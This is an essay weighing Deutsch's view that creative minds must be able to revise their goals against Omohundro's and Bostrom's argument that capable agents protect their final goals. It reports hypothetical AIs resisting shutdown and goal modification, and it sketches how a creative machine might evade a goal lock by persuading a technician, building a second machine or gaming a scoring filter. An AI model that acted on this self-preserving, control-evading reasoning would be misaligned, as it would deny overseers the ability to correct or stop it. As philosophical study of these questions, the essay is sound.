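# Whether a Creative General Intelligence Can Have Fixed, Unrevisable Goals

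## The two positions and what it means for a goal to be fixed

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can think about any subject a human being can. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a machine could have a fixed goal, meaning one that it starts with and keeps whatever it later learns. The physicist David Deutsch argues that it could not, because a mind that can create new explanations must also be able to criticise and replace its own goals. He concludes that people will have to educate an AGI much as they educate a child. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that a capable agent can think freely about everything and still keep its original goals, because giving them up would make the agent less likely to achieve them.

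The two positions disagree about an imaginary machine whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. In pursuit of that aim it does original physics, which includes noticing problems that nobody had noticed, guessing at explanations and devising experiments that could refute them. Bostrom would say that such a machine could exist and that it would keep its aim. His 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity. He finds it "perfectly possible" that the sole goal of such an intellect would be to make paperclips, and that it would resist any attempt to alter that goal.

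Deutsch would say that the description is incoherent. In his view, a machine that can do original physics can also ask whether paperclips are worth making, and can abandon that goal. If its builders make it unable to ask, it will also be worse at physics. In an essay published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he writes that anyone working towards programs "constitutionally incapable of violating predetermined constraints" is trying to engineer away creativity itself. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he adds that forcing a person's creativity into "a monomaniacal channel" makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, and he counts AGIs as persons.

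The debate in its present form goes back about two decades. In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for the First AGI Conference of early 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their goals from modification, but allowed that some exceptional systems will want to change theirs. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called Omohundro's work pioneering, named this tendency goal-content integrity, and added a separate claim about intelligence and goals, the orthogonality thesis. In the same year, the magazine Aeon published Deutsch's *Creative blocks*, the essay that the Oxford Martin School abridged, in which he dismissed the worry that an AGI might acquire the theory that the universe should consist of paperclips. His "Beyond Reward and Punishment" (2019) mentions Bostrom by name, but only in passing. Deutsch defended his view against the psychologist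 Steven Pinker in a conversation that the podcast host Joseph Walker published in late 2023.

### Goals, utility functions and two ideas of a clever machine

A final goal, which some writers call a "terminal goal", is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. For the machine in the example, making paperclips is the final goal. Getting steel, building factories, learning physics and surviving are instrumental goals.

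The dispute with Deutsch concerns final goals. Bostrom notes that an intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental goals as it learns more. A machine that wants paperclips will drop its planned steelworks if it discovers a flaw in them, but it will still want paperclips. He also distinguishes a change in a person's goals from a change in the person's beliefs about those goals. Someone who thought he wanted money, but always wanted his colleagues' respect, learns something about himself when he turns down a pay rise, though his final goal may be the same as before. Much of what looks like a change of purpose is a change in instrumental goals or in beliefs about one's goals.

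The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the reference pages of the AI Alignment Forum, that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could be good at physics without being curious about it. It would need only to understand, at least as well as people do, why certain kinds of investigation produce knowledge that will be useful later. A critic who says that the machine would neglect electromagnetism because it lacks curiosity is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the machine does.

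Writers on Omohundro's and Bostrom's side often represent final goals by a utility function, a rule U that gives every possible outcome a number. For the paperclip machine, U(outcome) is the number of paperclips that the outcome contains. An agent that is unsure what its actions will lead to can weight each outcome by its probability and choose the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome), summed over all outcomes.

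Assigning numerical utilities is useful when an agent wants several things at once. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, imagines a chess-playing robot that its owners also want to play checkers. The robot then has to know how much a game of one is worth relative to a game of the other, and a utility function specifies this. A utility function also rules out circular preferences. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who can keep travelling in a circle, using up time and energy without ever being better off by their own standards. No utility function can represent these preferences, because U(Memphis) would have to be greater than itself.

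A system's utility function may be implicit in its code. Omohundro allows that builders may at first leave a system's goals implicit in an algorithm, and he expects the system to want to make them explicit later. People may not have a utility function. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom describes human motivation as a mixture of competing drives, desires, plans and ideals, often with no top goal. He says his argument for lasting goals need not apply to human beings. It applies to a machine with a definite goal structure and a clear top goal. This is an assumption about the machine's design, and Deutsch would not grant it for an AGI.

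The two sides also differ on what it means for a machine to think well. By "intelligence" Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", or instrumental intelligence for short. He illustrates this deliberately narrow definition with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man will accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a twinge on Monday. Parfit holds that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and claims only that the man might plan flawlessly to satisfy it.

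Deutsch defines creativity as the ability to create new explanations by guessing and criticising, without a preset test of success. He uses the term "universal explainer" for a being that can in principle understand anything that can be understood, and he thinks that humans are universal explainers and that AGIs will be too. On this definition, he argues, Bayesian updating, the standard method for adjusting probabilities to new evidence, is not creative, because it can only choose among existing guesses or fine-tune them. An AGI, Deutsch writes, has "no fixed, testable criterion for what shall be a successful output". He thinks ordinary programs get their power from having such a criterion, and that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design of 1948 has come from restricting the search more tightly to lines of play likely to reach the goal.

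The two sides therefore also disagree about whether enough instrumental intelligence would amount to creativity. Bostrom included scientific creativity in his 2003 definition of superintelligence and defined intelligence by planning and prediction in 2012, apparently seeing no conflict between the two. Deutsch thinks that searching for the best route to a set target is a different kind of process from producing new explanations. The paperclip physicist is a useful test case because it has to do both well.

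### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argued in 2012 that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that an agent could in principle have "more or less any final goal", almost regardless of how intelligent it was. On this view, a superintelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

Bostrom's phrase "more or less" covers several qualifications. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motives. For an agent to have a goal, the goal must also connect with the way the agent makes decisions, and that connection may itself require some intelligence. If an intelligent mind could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid, it might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns intelligence only in the thin sense. Even if full rationality required a person to care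 about certain things, or if there were moral facts that moved anyone who fully understood them, an agent could still be a superb planner while lacking whatever faculty that understanding requires.

The thesis concerns which minds are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy in practice, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence. Yudkowsky likewise calls it a claim about the space of possible designs, which leaves open what researchers will want to build. Readers often infer more from it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from "almost any pairing is possible" to "intelligence tells you nothing about goals", and then concluding that a friendly AI is very unlikely. In an informal poll for that post, 14 of 16 respondents took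 the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose the weaker reading. The samples are tiny and the wording plainly mattered, but the criticism is sound, because showing that a mind could exist does not show how often anyone would produce one.

Another limit of the orthogonality thesis matters more for the question of fixed goals. A mind can occupy one point on Bostrom's graph today and a different point tomorrow. Stuart Armstrong, who defended a restricted version of the thesis in *General purpose intelligence*, says he will not try to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely "in any dynamical sense". He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. Deutsch could accept this about a creative machine at a given moment, since it might well be keen on paperclips this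 week. The claim that it would still be keen on them after a thousand years of physics is separate, and depends on goal-content integrity rather than orthogonality.

Yudkowsky's stronger form of the thesis does cover whether an agent can keep its goal over time. It holds that pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself, and that the agent need not be twisted or inefficient or have "any weird defects of reflectivity". He says it would be false if a machine could keep wanting paperclips only because a defect hid their pointlessness from it, and if that defect limited its intelligence. It would also be in doubt if working out how to keep pursuing paperclips turned out to be especially hard. Deutsch believes that something close to these conditions holds for creative minds, so he and Yudkowsky directly disagree about something that could in principle be observed.

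Part of the disagreement is over what "general" means. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, transcribed by Walker, Pinker asks why a machine could not be a contented slave forever if its makers gave it goals unlike ours. Deutsch replies that in that case he "wouldn't call it general". That reply alone would settle little, because, as Yudkowsky argues about definitions of intelligence, a machine able to enclose a star in solar collectors has the same power whatever anyone calls it. But Deutsch also claims that the obedient machine would run into problems it could not solve, and that claim does not depend on the definition of "general".

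### Four things that "fixed" can mean

The two sides mean different things by "fixed". The word can describe a goal's history, the agent's attitude to the goal, a limit on what the agent can do, or a limit on what the agent can think.

| Sense of "fixed" | Can the agent think about a different goal? | Can it change its goal by its own efforts? | What keeps the goal in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable: the goal never in fact changes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Anything, including luck |
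| Protected: the agent chooses to keep it | Yes | Yes | The agent's own preference |
| Locked: the agent cannot change it | Perhaps | No | Some barrier that defeats its attempts |
| No alternative thinkable: the agent cannot consider another | No | Not deliberately | The question never comes up |

A goal can be stable without being protected, only because nothing ever disturbed it. A protected goal can still change, because the agent may make a mistake while rewriting its own code, or someone stronger may rewrite it. "Locked" describes only what the agent can do to itself, so other people may still be able to change a locked goal.

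The table's second column groups together three steps between having one goal and having another. An agent considers a different goal when it forms the idea and works out what pursuing it would involve. It endorses the goal when it judges that goal better than its current one. It adopts the goal when the goal begins to govern what it does. The paperclip physicist can consider other goals as often as it likes. It can predict in detail what it would do if it wanted to cure diseases, and it might need to, for instance when it bargains with doctors over steel.

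The second step depends on the standard by which a mind judges its goals. In Yudkowsky's description, a paperclip maximiser considering whether to rewrite itself judges the new version by how many paperclips it would produce. It does not ask whether making paperclips is a justified aim, so it never finds that aim unjustified. Deutsch regards objectives as ideas like any others, so he thinks a creative mind can always ask whether its aims are justified.

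An agent can decide to adopt a goal before it endorses that goal, because its present goals can give it reasons to do so. Bostrom gives the example of someone who does not much like children but decides to have one, foreseeing that he will come to value the child for its own sake. He may want the role of a parent, or want to become a person who cares in that way.

Deutsch's example of a fixed goal is an ordinary chess program. From any position, the program searches a finite tree of possible continuations for a branch that ends in checkmate or, failing that, in a draw, and it scores the branches by the same goal. An AGI could decide not to win, switch mid-game to the most interesting continuation, or invent another game. The program can do none of this because, in Deutsch's view, its designers have removed the capacity for such ideas, and that removal is what enables it to play chess. But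 the goal is fixed only in the sense that the program can't change it. A programmer could rewrite the scoring rule so that the engine played to lose, and nothing in the engine would prevent the change.

Omohundro's example is also a chess player, but his robot can model itself and foresee the effects of altering its own software. It would resist any attempt to switch it off, because it can't win games while it is off. It can also represent a future in which it no longer cares about chess, and it protects its goal by avoiding that future, which would contain fewer wins. Deutsch's claim that a chess machine is no model for a general mind doesn't contradict Omohundro's claim that a chess machine could be dangerous, because only Omohundro's machine can think about its own future.

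Suppose that a woman promises to look after her sick brother for as long as he lives. Every year or so someone offers her a job abroad, and she sometimes thinks that she would have a better life there, but she stays. She has considered another course and at times endorsed it, but she has not adopted it, although she could leave at any time. She has a protected goal, but it is not obvious which goal she is protecting. Perhaps she still wants her brother's welfare for its own sake. Or perhaps that desire has faded and she now values keeping her word, in which case nursing him has become a means. Bostrom describes an artificial counterpart, an agent that needs others to trust it and so might adopt honouring its past commitments as a new final goal and let its partners verify the change. The woman would behave the same way with either goal, so a record of steady conduct cannot by itself show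 what is fixed or in which sense.

**An addict who wants to stop** can imagine life without the drug, judges that life better, and tries to quit, but each attempt fails. He considers and endorses the alternative but does not adopt it. While this lasts, his desire for the drug is locked. One may object that a craving is not a final goal but a force that interferes with his goals, and Bostrom's remark about competing human drives gives this objection some weight. Even so, the case distinguishes being unable to drop an aim from being unable to think about it. It also suggests that a lock on one desire need not prevent thought about other subjects, since the addict could still be a good physicist.

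### Which sense each side needs

Deutsch objects most strongly to goals to which no alternative is thinkable, because of what he takes a creative mind to be. "To an AGI, the whole space of ideas must be open," he writes, and nobody should be able to know in advance which ideas the program can never contemplate. He also objects to locked goals, largely because of how he thinks a creative mind should be treated. He says that deliberately building an AGI that cannot help playing chess would be as immoral as raising a child without the mental capacity to choose a path in life, and that some of the AGIs built that way would sooner or later rebel.

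Neither objection applies directly to a protected goal. In the conversation with Pinker, Deutsch says that a creative system needs values which it is "capable of changing". The woman with the sick brother can change hers, and so can Omohundro's robot, which could edit its own code but prefers not to. To rule out the paperclip physicist altogether, Deutsch has to show that a creative mind would eventually use its ability to revise its final goal, or at least that nobody could count on it never doing so.

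The argument from goal-content integrity supports protected goals and nothing stronger. Bostrom claims in 2003 that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will stay friendly, or at least will not deliberately rid itself of the trait. That leaves room for accidents, outside interference and the special circumstances in which he thinks an agent would have reason to change its own goals. The argument does not support locks, and Omohundro is scornful of them. If designers block a machine's access to its own code, he says, or give it a kind of nausea at the thought of altering itself, a sufficiently intelligent machine will treat the barrier as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second machine to do what it cannot. His subject is attempts to prevent self-improvement, but the reasoning extends to goals, because a lock works poorly when the agent has reason to open it. On his account,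 a goal stays in place because the agent has no wish to change it.

On locked goals, Omohundro and Deutsch are closer to each other than either is to an engineer who hopes to build a permanent purpose into a thinking machine. They disagree about the standard by which a creative mind judges a proposed change of goal. If the standard is its present goal, the paperclip physicist can examine every alternative anyone has ever thought of and will almost always find that adopting it would yield fewer paperclips. This protects the goal, but the protection may not last if a mind that can criticise anything must eventually criticise that standard too.

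## Deutsch's argument that creativity requires revisable goals

Most of Deutsch's argument is in "Beyond Reward and Punishment", and the rest is in *Creative blocks*. He does not set it out in steps, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. A general intelligence is a program that can create new explanations.
2. A mind creates explanations by guessing and criticising. This is a search through possible ideas, with no predetermined objective and no criterion that marks an idea as true.
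3. Objectives are ideas like any others. The mind makes them and improves them in the course of the same search.
4. Nobody can know in advance which ideas a problem will require, so closing off part of the space of ideas damages the search.
5. Imposing a permanent goal on a mind closes off part of the space of ideas.

Therefore a mind with an imposed, permanent goal is either not a general intelligence or an impaired one.

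Deutsch leaves the fifth premise unstated. His argument depends heavily on it, because a machine might be able to think about every possible goal and still adopt only one.

### Universal explainers

The first premise is partly a definition and partly a claim about what comes with the ability to explain. Deutsch thinks that any mind with this ability is a universal explainer. Half of the case he made to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, concerns hardware. A brain, like an ordinary computer, can run any program within its limits of speed and memory, and people can raise both limits by adding machinery. If some part of the brain produces love or mathematical insight, it does so by passing signals and changing chemical concentrations. A device that computed the same signals and concentrations could replace it.

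The other half concerns software, and Patel was less willing to accept it. He cited a survey that put between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans in the lowest band of literacy, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch thought that they could learn to understand it. Except in cases of brain damage, he said, they lack only knowledge and the wish to acquire it, and some of them might have as much to learn as a person from a prehistoric culture. Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, which suggests a difference in hardware. Deutsch answered that the twins might share some unknown feature that affects how adults treat them.

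Everyone supposes the paperclip physicist to be as universal as any human being, so the dispute about fixed goals doesn't depend on who is right about the twins. It matters more that universality implies little about what a mind will want. Deutsch's own example is his follower Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin. Nothing in Hall's brain prevents him from learning it, but Deutsch predicts that he never will, because he will never want it enough to go through the process. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser might be able to take up curing diseases as an end in itself, but never want to. Deutsch adds that wants change with circumstances. Relatives of his who had to emigrate quickly learned languages that they had never wished to speak. Presumably, though, they learned them for reasons they already had, such as the need to earn a living.

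Patel also described a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps at a door handle, though it has never seen another animal open a door that way. If the cat is guessing and testing, then creativity exists in limited forms. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program, which would lead another cat to do the same in the same circumstances, and that no cat can tell a story. If Deutsch is wrong, a machine might be creative about physics but not about its own purposes, a possibility he rejects. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and Its Risks*, he told an audience at Trinity College, Cambridge, that AI, considered as a computer program, is the opposite of AGI.

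### A search with no set objective

In *Creative blocks*, Deutsch argues that programmers cannot specify creativity the way they specify everything else a program does. Suppose a customer orders a program that can explain dark matter. To list the explanations the program may give, the programmers would have to think of them first, so none would be new.

But people can often recognise things they could not have listed. A locksmith can check that a key turns without knowing its shape beforehand, and a program could reject every guess about dark matter that conflicts with astronomers' data. Deutsch would answer that this isn't enough, because bad explanations can fit the data too. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that there is no criterion of truth, or even of probable truth.

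This is plausible as a claim about explanations, but it has less bearing on goals. Physicists have no test that certifies a theory as true, but they can easily test whether a machine has made a paperclip. The paperclip physicist can develop a new theory of metals through guesses and criticism. It would have no more assurance than any other physicist that the theory is right, but it could still use the theory for a purpose that never changes.

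Deutsch contrasts a chess engine, which improves by narrowing its attention, with an AGI, which may decline to win. He says an AGI gets better at chess by thinking thoughts that an engine cannot have. It might enjoy the game, try to win with an amusing arrangement of the pieces, or borrow an idea from some other interest. But this contrast blurs two kinds of test, one that selects which lines of play to examine and one that scores the results. The narrowness Deutsch describes comes from the selecting, while the engine's goal is in the scoring. Programmers could have the engine examine far stranger moves without changing how it scores them. Likewise, a grandmaster who badly needs the prize money can have every thought on Deutsch's list and still judge each move by whether it helps to win.

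Deutsch has described an open search with a fixed standard. In *The Deutsch Files III*, a conversation with the investor Naval (2024), he said that being universal means being able to reach any idea and criticise it. Evolution can alter a wing only in small steps, each of which must leave a living animal, but an engineer can leap to a new kind of tailplane in one sentence. An engineer who wonders on the way to work whether wings could be made of paper can reject the idea without building the aeroplane. The obvious reason for rejecting it is that the aeroplane would not fly, and the engineer did not need to revise the standard that aeroplanes must fly to have the idea.

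Evolution has produced great novelty under a fixed test. In the same interview, Deutsch said that the pterodactyl's ability to fly had existed in none of its ancestors. Yet both before and after wings evolved, the variants that lasted were those that left more copies of their genes. Deutsch could fairly reply that evolution doesn't create explanations. He also pointed out that it will never produce a defence against asteroids, because an impact every few million years exerts no steady pressure on a species. The example therefore supports only the conclusion that a fixed standard is compatible with a great deal of invention.

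### By what standard a mind chooses its objectives

Deutsch writes that a person's objectives are "continually modified and improved". To improve something is to make it better by some standard, so he needs to explain where the standard comes from. A critic writing as EpistemicHope raises this problem in *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*. ("Crit Rats" are critical rationalists, the followers of Popper and Deutsch.) EpistemicHope accepts much of Deutsch's picture, including that an AGI's goals will be ideas stored like any others, that they will probably change, and that locking today's human values into a machine would be abhorrent. But EpistemicHope argues that an agent can evaluate a goal only by using other goals it already has.

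The example is a student who plans to become a doctor and is having second thoughts. He asks whether medicine would make him happy, how many lives he would save, how much he would earn, and whether he is only trying to please his parents. With each question, he tests the plan against something else he cares about. If a stranger urges him to spend his life painting things orange because the world would then contain more orange things, he can agree that it would and still not be persuaded. He can also ask whether earning money matters, but he will answer by thinking about security, holidays, or what he could give to charity.

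This questioning must either stop or go in a circle. If it stops, the student has reached final goals, which he holds for no further reason. If it goes in a circle, he holds each goal for the sake of the next, and the last for the sake of the first. EpistemicHope treats such a circle as equivalent to a single final goal, because it supports everything else the agent wants. A machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips can understand any argument for changing its mind, but will be persuaded only by arguments about paperclips.

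Deutsch's answer comes from Popper, who denied that knowledge has foundations. Popper held that people cannot justify a theory but only criticise it, and that they can also criticise the standards they use to do so. Deutsch writes that an AGI must choose its ideas by "methods, criteria, and objectives that are also the program's own". The student can use his wish to save lives to criticise his wish for money. A year later, if he is exhausted, he can use his wish for a tolerable life to criticise his zeal for saving lives.

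A mind can revise its aims without one fixed standard for judging everything else. If it has twenty aims, it can revise each in light of the other nineteen, and after enough revisions it might hold none of the original twenty. EpistemicHope points out that one could still trace the mind's reasons back to the "seed goals" it started with, and is unsure whether an agent could ever abandon all of them. But the mind's later aims could be traceable to its seed goals without resembling them much.

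The reply does not work for the paperclip machine, because criticism starts from a conflict between things the critic takes seriously, and a machine with one final goal cares about nothing else that could conflict with it. Popper was explaining how people can do without justification for their beliefs, whereas EpistemicHope is asking what gives an agent a reason to care about something. Even if knowledge has no foundations, that does not give the machine a second thing to care about.

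Deutsch might say that science supplies a standard for criticizing goals. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that changing their details spoils them. A machine that does good physics must have some such standard. If it applied the standard to its own goal of making paperclips, it would notice that it could replace paperclips with staples and leave its understanding of the world intact. But "make paperclips" is not an explanation. The machine would have to want its goals, as well as its theories, to be hard to vary, and doing physics does not require that.

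The third premise therefore describes minds with many competing aims, such as people's. To apply it to a mind built around a single aim, Deutsch has to assume that nobody can build such a mind that is also creative. EpistemicHope finds this odd in someone who stresses that computers are universal, and asks why a computer that can run any program could not run a creative paperclip maximiser. This objection is too quick, because a universal computer can run any program that exists, but some descriptions match no program. For example, no program finishes on every input and also runs for ever on one of them. If creativity and a permanent goal were incompatible in the same way, no computer could run a creative paperclip maximiser either, but Deutsch would have to demonstrate the incompatibility.

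### Ideas that nobody can rule out in advance

Deutsch's best example for the fourth premise comes from his conversation with Pinker, which Walker published. If someone in 1900 had asked what knowledge people would need to produce as much electricity as they wanted in 2000, nobody would have mentioned the properties of the uranium atom. A machine built in 1900 that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch thinks that every line of research eventually leads outside the limits people set for it beforehand, so a machine confined to those limits will stop making progress. He adds that the knowledge needed to win the Second World War included pure mathematics and how to solve crosswords.

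Pinker could see why the machine's knowledge had to be unconstrained, but asked why its goals did too. The question is apt because the goal in the uranium story never changes, since people wanted electricity in both 1900 and 2000. Deutsch replied that goals are a matter of morality, which raises the question of whether a creative mind would discover moral truths and be moved by them. He also said that a creative system always has to deal with conflicting goals. In 1900 it would have had to choose between steam engines, electrochemistry and solar energy, and it would have needed values it could change to do so. Otherwise it would exhaust the possibilities of the morality its makers had programmed into it. But steam and sunlight are means of producing electricity, and a machine can switch from one to the other because its goal is still to produce electricity.

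A better example for Deutsch's argument comes from the history of geometry. In 1733 the Italian priest Girolamo Saccheri published what he took to be a proof of Euclid's parallel postulate. He had assumed that the postulate was false and, while looking for a contradiction, derived many theorems of non-Euclidean geometry, which he rejected as repugnant to the nature of the straight line. About a century later János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky gave up trying to prove the postulate and accepted the new geometry as a subject in its own right. Saccheri had already derived much of the mathematics, but his goal of proving the postulate prevented him from recognizing it as a new geometry.

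Bostrom or Omohundro could accept all of this. An agent ought to drop the goal of proving the postulate once it stops being useful, and the paperclip physicist, which has no devotion to Euclid, might have dropped it sooner than Saccheri did. The story shows that a creative mind has to be free to change what it is working on, but it would count against permanent final goals only if the final goal were itself the obstacle. A machine whose final goal was to prove the parallel postulate from Euclid's other axioms would be stuck, because no such proof exists. It would be a poor geometer, though it might become very good at whatever seemed likely to help, such as building larger computers.

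The uranium example therefore supports the fourth premise but not the fifth. Builders who fix a machine's goal by deleting its ability to think about purposes close off ideas, and the damage could spread. For instance, the machine might not understand why doctors refuse to sell it their steel. But a machine with a protected goal has lost no ideas, because it can consider any purpose and still prefer the one it has.

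### What a fixed purpose would cost

Deutsch concludes that a mind with an imposed goal is either not an AGI or an impaired one. He sometimes makes it true by definition that such a mind is not an AGI. In the essay that the Oxford Martin School abridged, he writes that a program lacking "even a single cognitive ability that is characteristic of people" would not be an AGI. More recently, in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he describes human thinking as "primarily about choosing motivations". Some of his defenders also begin with definitions. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post presenting Brett Hall's criticisms, traces the confusion about AGI to a failure to define what a person is.

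On these definitions, a machine that cannot choose its motivations is neither a person nor an AGI. But the definitions do not establish how well such a machine could design a reactor or outwit a government. That depends on whether it would be less capable than a mind that could choose its motivations.

Deutsch argues that creativity requires revisable goals because monomania impairs a mind that meets unforeseen difficulties. He thinks the whole human species was once impaired in this way. Early people could already think, since they learned complicated skills by working out what others were trying to do, yet they invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. He attributes this to adults training every child to feel dread and revulsion at new behaviour, until people were "psychologically unable to deviate" from tradition. He writes that by adulthood they "had in effect been reduced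 to AIs".

Deutsch concedes that prehistoric people lived like this even after their mental potential was fully human. If so, universal explainers have spent their whole lives with aims they could not change, and such a mind can have a fixed goal, though not without drawbacks. By Deutsch's own theory, these people needed creative guesses to learn their traditions at all, and he describes their creativity as diverted rather than absent. This makes it hard for him to reply that they had stopped being creative and so are not examples of creative minds with fixed goals.

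Prehistory is weak evidence of how much a fixed purpose would hinder the paperclip physicist. On Deutsch's account, prehistoric societies suppressed novelty of every kind, and people who dread new ideas will have few of them. The makers of a paperclip maximiser would fix its goal but welcome every discovery that served it. Isolating the effect of a fixed purpose would require comparing minds that were equally free to invent but differed in whether they could change their purposes. Deutsch's explanation of the stasis is also open to dispute. He mentions the writer Matt Ridley's view that larger populations progress faster, and replies that population has never been the biggest factor, citing ancient Athens. Athens may show that a small population can be brilliant, but it was a trading city with writing, so we can infer little from it about small, scattered bands that had neither.

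When Hall and Naval interviewed Deutsch, Hall suggested a version of the impairment claim that applies to people alive today. He conjectured that adults learn less readily than infants because punishment and embarrassment at school have taught them to associate learning with pain. Deutsch found this plausible but said he wouldn't be surprised if it were false, since some children get through the same treatment easily. He cited Mozart, whose elders made him perform for money "like a performing monkey", but who learned music better than anyone else of his time and kept improving until he died. Hall and Deutsch were discussing coercion rather than fixed goals, but Mozart's case suggests that someone under heavy pressure in one direction can remain extremely creative, at least in that direction.

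A better reason to expect a single purpose to be a disadvantage is that useful knowledge often comes from people who were looking for something else. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896 while studying phosphorescent salts, with no thought of generating power. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have to justify such research by its expected benefit to paperclip production, and decide how many resources to give it without knowing what it might find. Yudkowsky answers that the machine need only understand how useful curiosity is, and it could certainly learn from the history of science that research with no practical aim has often proved useful. Whether it would choose its investigations as well as someone who loved the subject is an empirical question, and nobody has found a way to test it on such a machine.

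Deutsch regards the impairment as fortunate because it weakens the enemies of civilisation, but it would have to be severe to offer much protection. Haggstrom (2022) quotes an admirer of Deutsch who thinks it would be, and who writes that anyone trying to limit a universal system with no workarounds must be willing to lose "virtually all functionality". The same admirer estimates that an AGI with a thousand times the power of a human brain would be roughly as good as a thousand people. On that estimate, an AGI that powerful could lose nine-tenths of its creativity to a fixed purpose and still do the work of a hundred people. Deutsch responds to worries about faster hardware by saying that people will use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Perhaps they will, but then their safety would depend more on the technology than on any weakness in the machine.

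### What nobody can prove about an AGI

Deutsch could make the more modest claim that, even if a creative mind might keep one goal forever, perhaps nobody could know beforehand that it would. He writes that nobody can examine an AGI before it starts and prove which thoughts it will never have, and that the only way to find out is to run the program. He does not attribute this to chance, since he allows that the program may be entirely deterministic.

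Deutsch cites no theorem, but his claim resembles one that the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack, such as giving the answer "staples" to at least one question. It states that no single procedure can examine every possible program and always report correctly whether it has that property.

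The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program answers "staples". To find out whether some program P ever finishes, one could write a second program that runs P and then answers "staples" to every question. The second program gives that answer only if P finishes, so applying the checker to it would show whether P finishes. This method would work for any P, which Turing proved is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

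Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program. For example, a program consisting of the single instruction "print 7" will never print "staples". Engineers who build a machine are in a much better position than someone who has to judge arbitrary programs, because they can write the program so that the proof is easy.

Suppose that they build a machine with a creative part, C, and a scoring rule, U. C can do anything that a mind can do, including rewriting itself. A small fixed program receives each of C's instructions. It ignores any instruction to write to the area of memory that holds U, and it carries out all the others. The engineers can now prove that U never changes:

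- At the start, the protected memory holds U.
- If it holds U after n steps, then at step n + 1 the machine either writes somewhere else or writes nothing, so the memory still holds U after n + 1 steps.
- Therefore it holds U after any number of steps.

The proof never mentions what C is thinking, so it makes no difference that nobody can predict C's thoughts.

The engineers have proved that U will stay the same, but C might simply stop consulting it. They could prevent that by having the machine act only on whichever of C's plans U scores highest, but C might then submit only the plans it favours. C might also talk a technician into replacing the memory or, as Omohundro warned about barriers in general, build a second machine that has no such barrier. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as designed. Proving that U will go on controlling everything a creative machine brings about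 is much harder than proving that U stays the same, and Deutsch is right to doubt that anyone could do it for a mind they did not understand.

But Deutsch's claim was about what an AGI will think, while the doubt is about what it will do. The machine C can contemplate any idea, and nobody can say in advance which ideas it will never contemplate. It therefore meets Deutsch's requirement that the whole space of ideas be open, even though its scoring rule is provably permanent.

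Deutsch's claim also goes well beyond Rice's theorem, which leaves open what anyone can prove about a particular program. He says that no such proof is possible for any AGI, but he offers no derivation, and by his own account he could not have one yet. In the interview with Naval, Hall told Deutsch that a journalist had quoted him as saying that Popper "proves" that AI cannot be superintelligent. Deutsch denied having said it and added that it is impossible to prove anything about AGI without a theory of AGI, since nobody can prove things about what they cannot define. The same applies to his statement about what an AGI won't eventually think, which is a conjecture about minds that nobody yet knows how to build. If it is correct, people building an AGI have a reason not to rely on locking its goals.

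## Why a capable agent would protect its final goals

Engineers who cannot reliably lock a machine's goals may not need to, if the machine has its own reasons to keep them. Omohundro and Bostrom think that almost any capable agent would have such reasons. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An agent chooses between acts by predicting what each would lead to and judging the results by its present final goals.
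2. Changing a final goal, or letting someone else change it, is one of those acts.
3. What the agent does in future will depend on the final goals it has then.
4. If it has different goals then, it will usually achieve less of what it wants now.

Therefore an agent that understands all this will usually keep its final goals and try to stop anyone from changing them.

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro summarized the argument as "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility". The paperclip physicist wants paperclips, and a future version of itself that still wants them is a means of getting them, just as a steelworks is. This holds even if the physicist neither likes its goal nor thinks it worthy. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, explain that it would judge a new goal, such as making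 thumbtacks, by its old one because it still has the old goal while deciding whether to switch.

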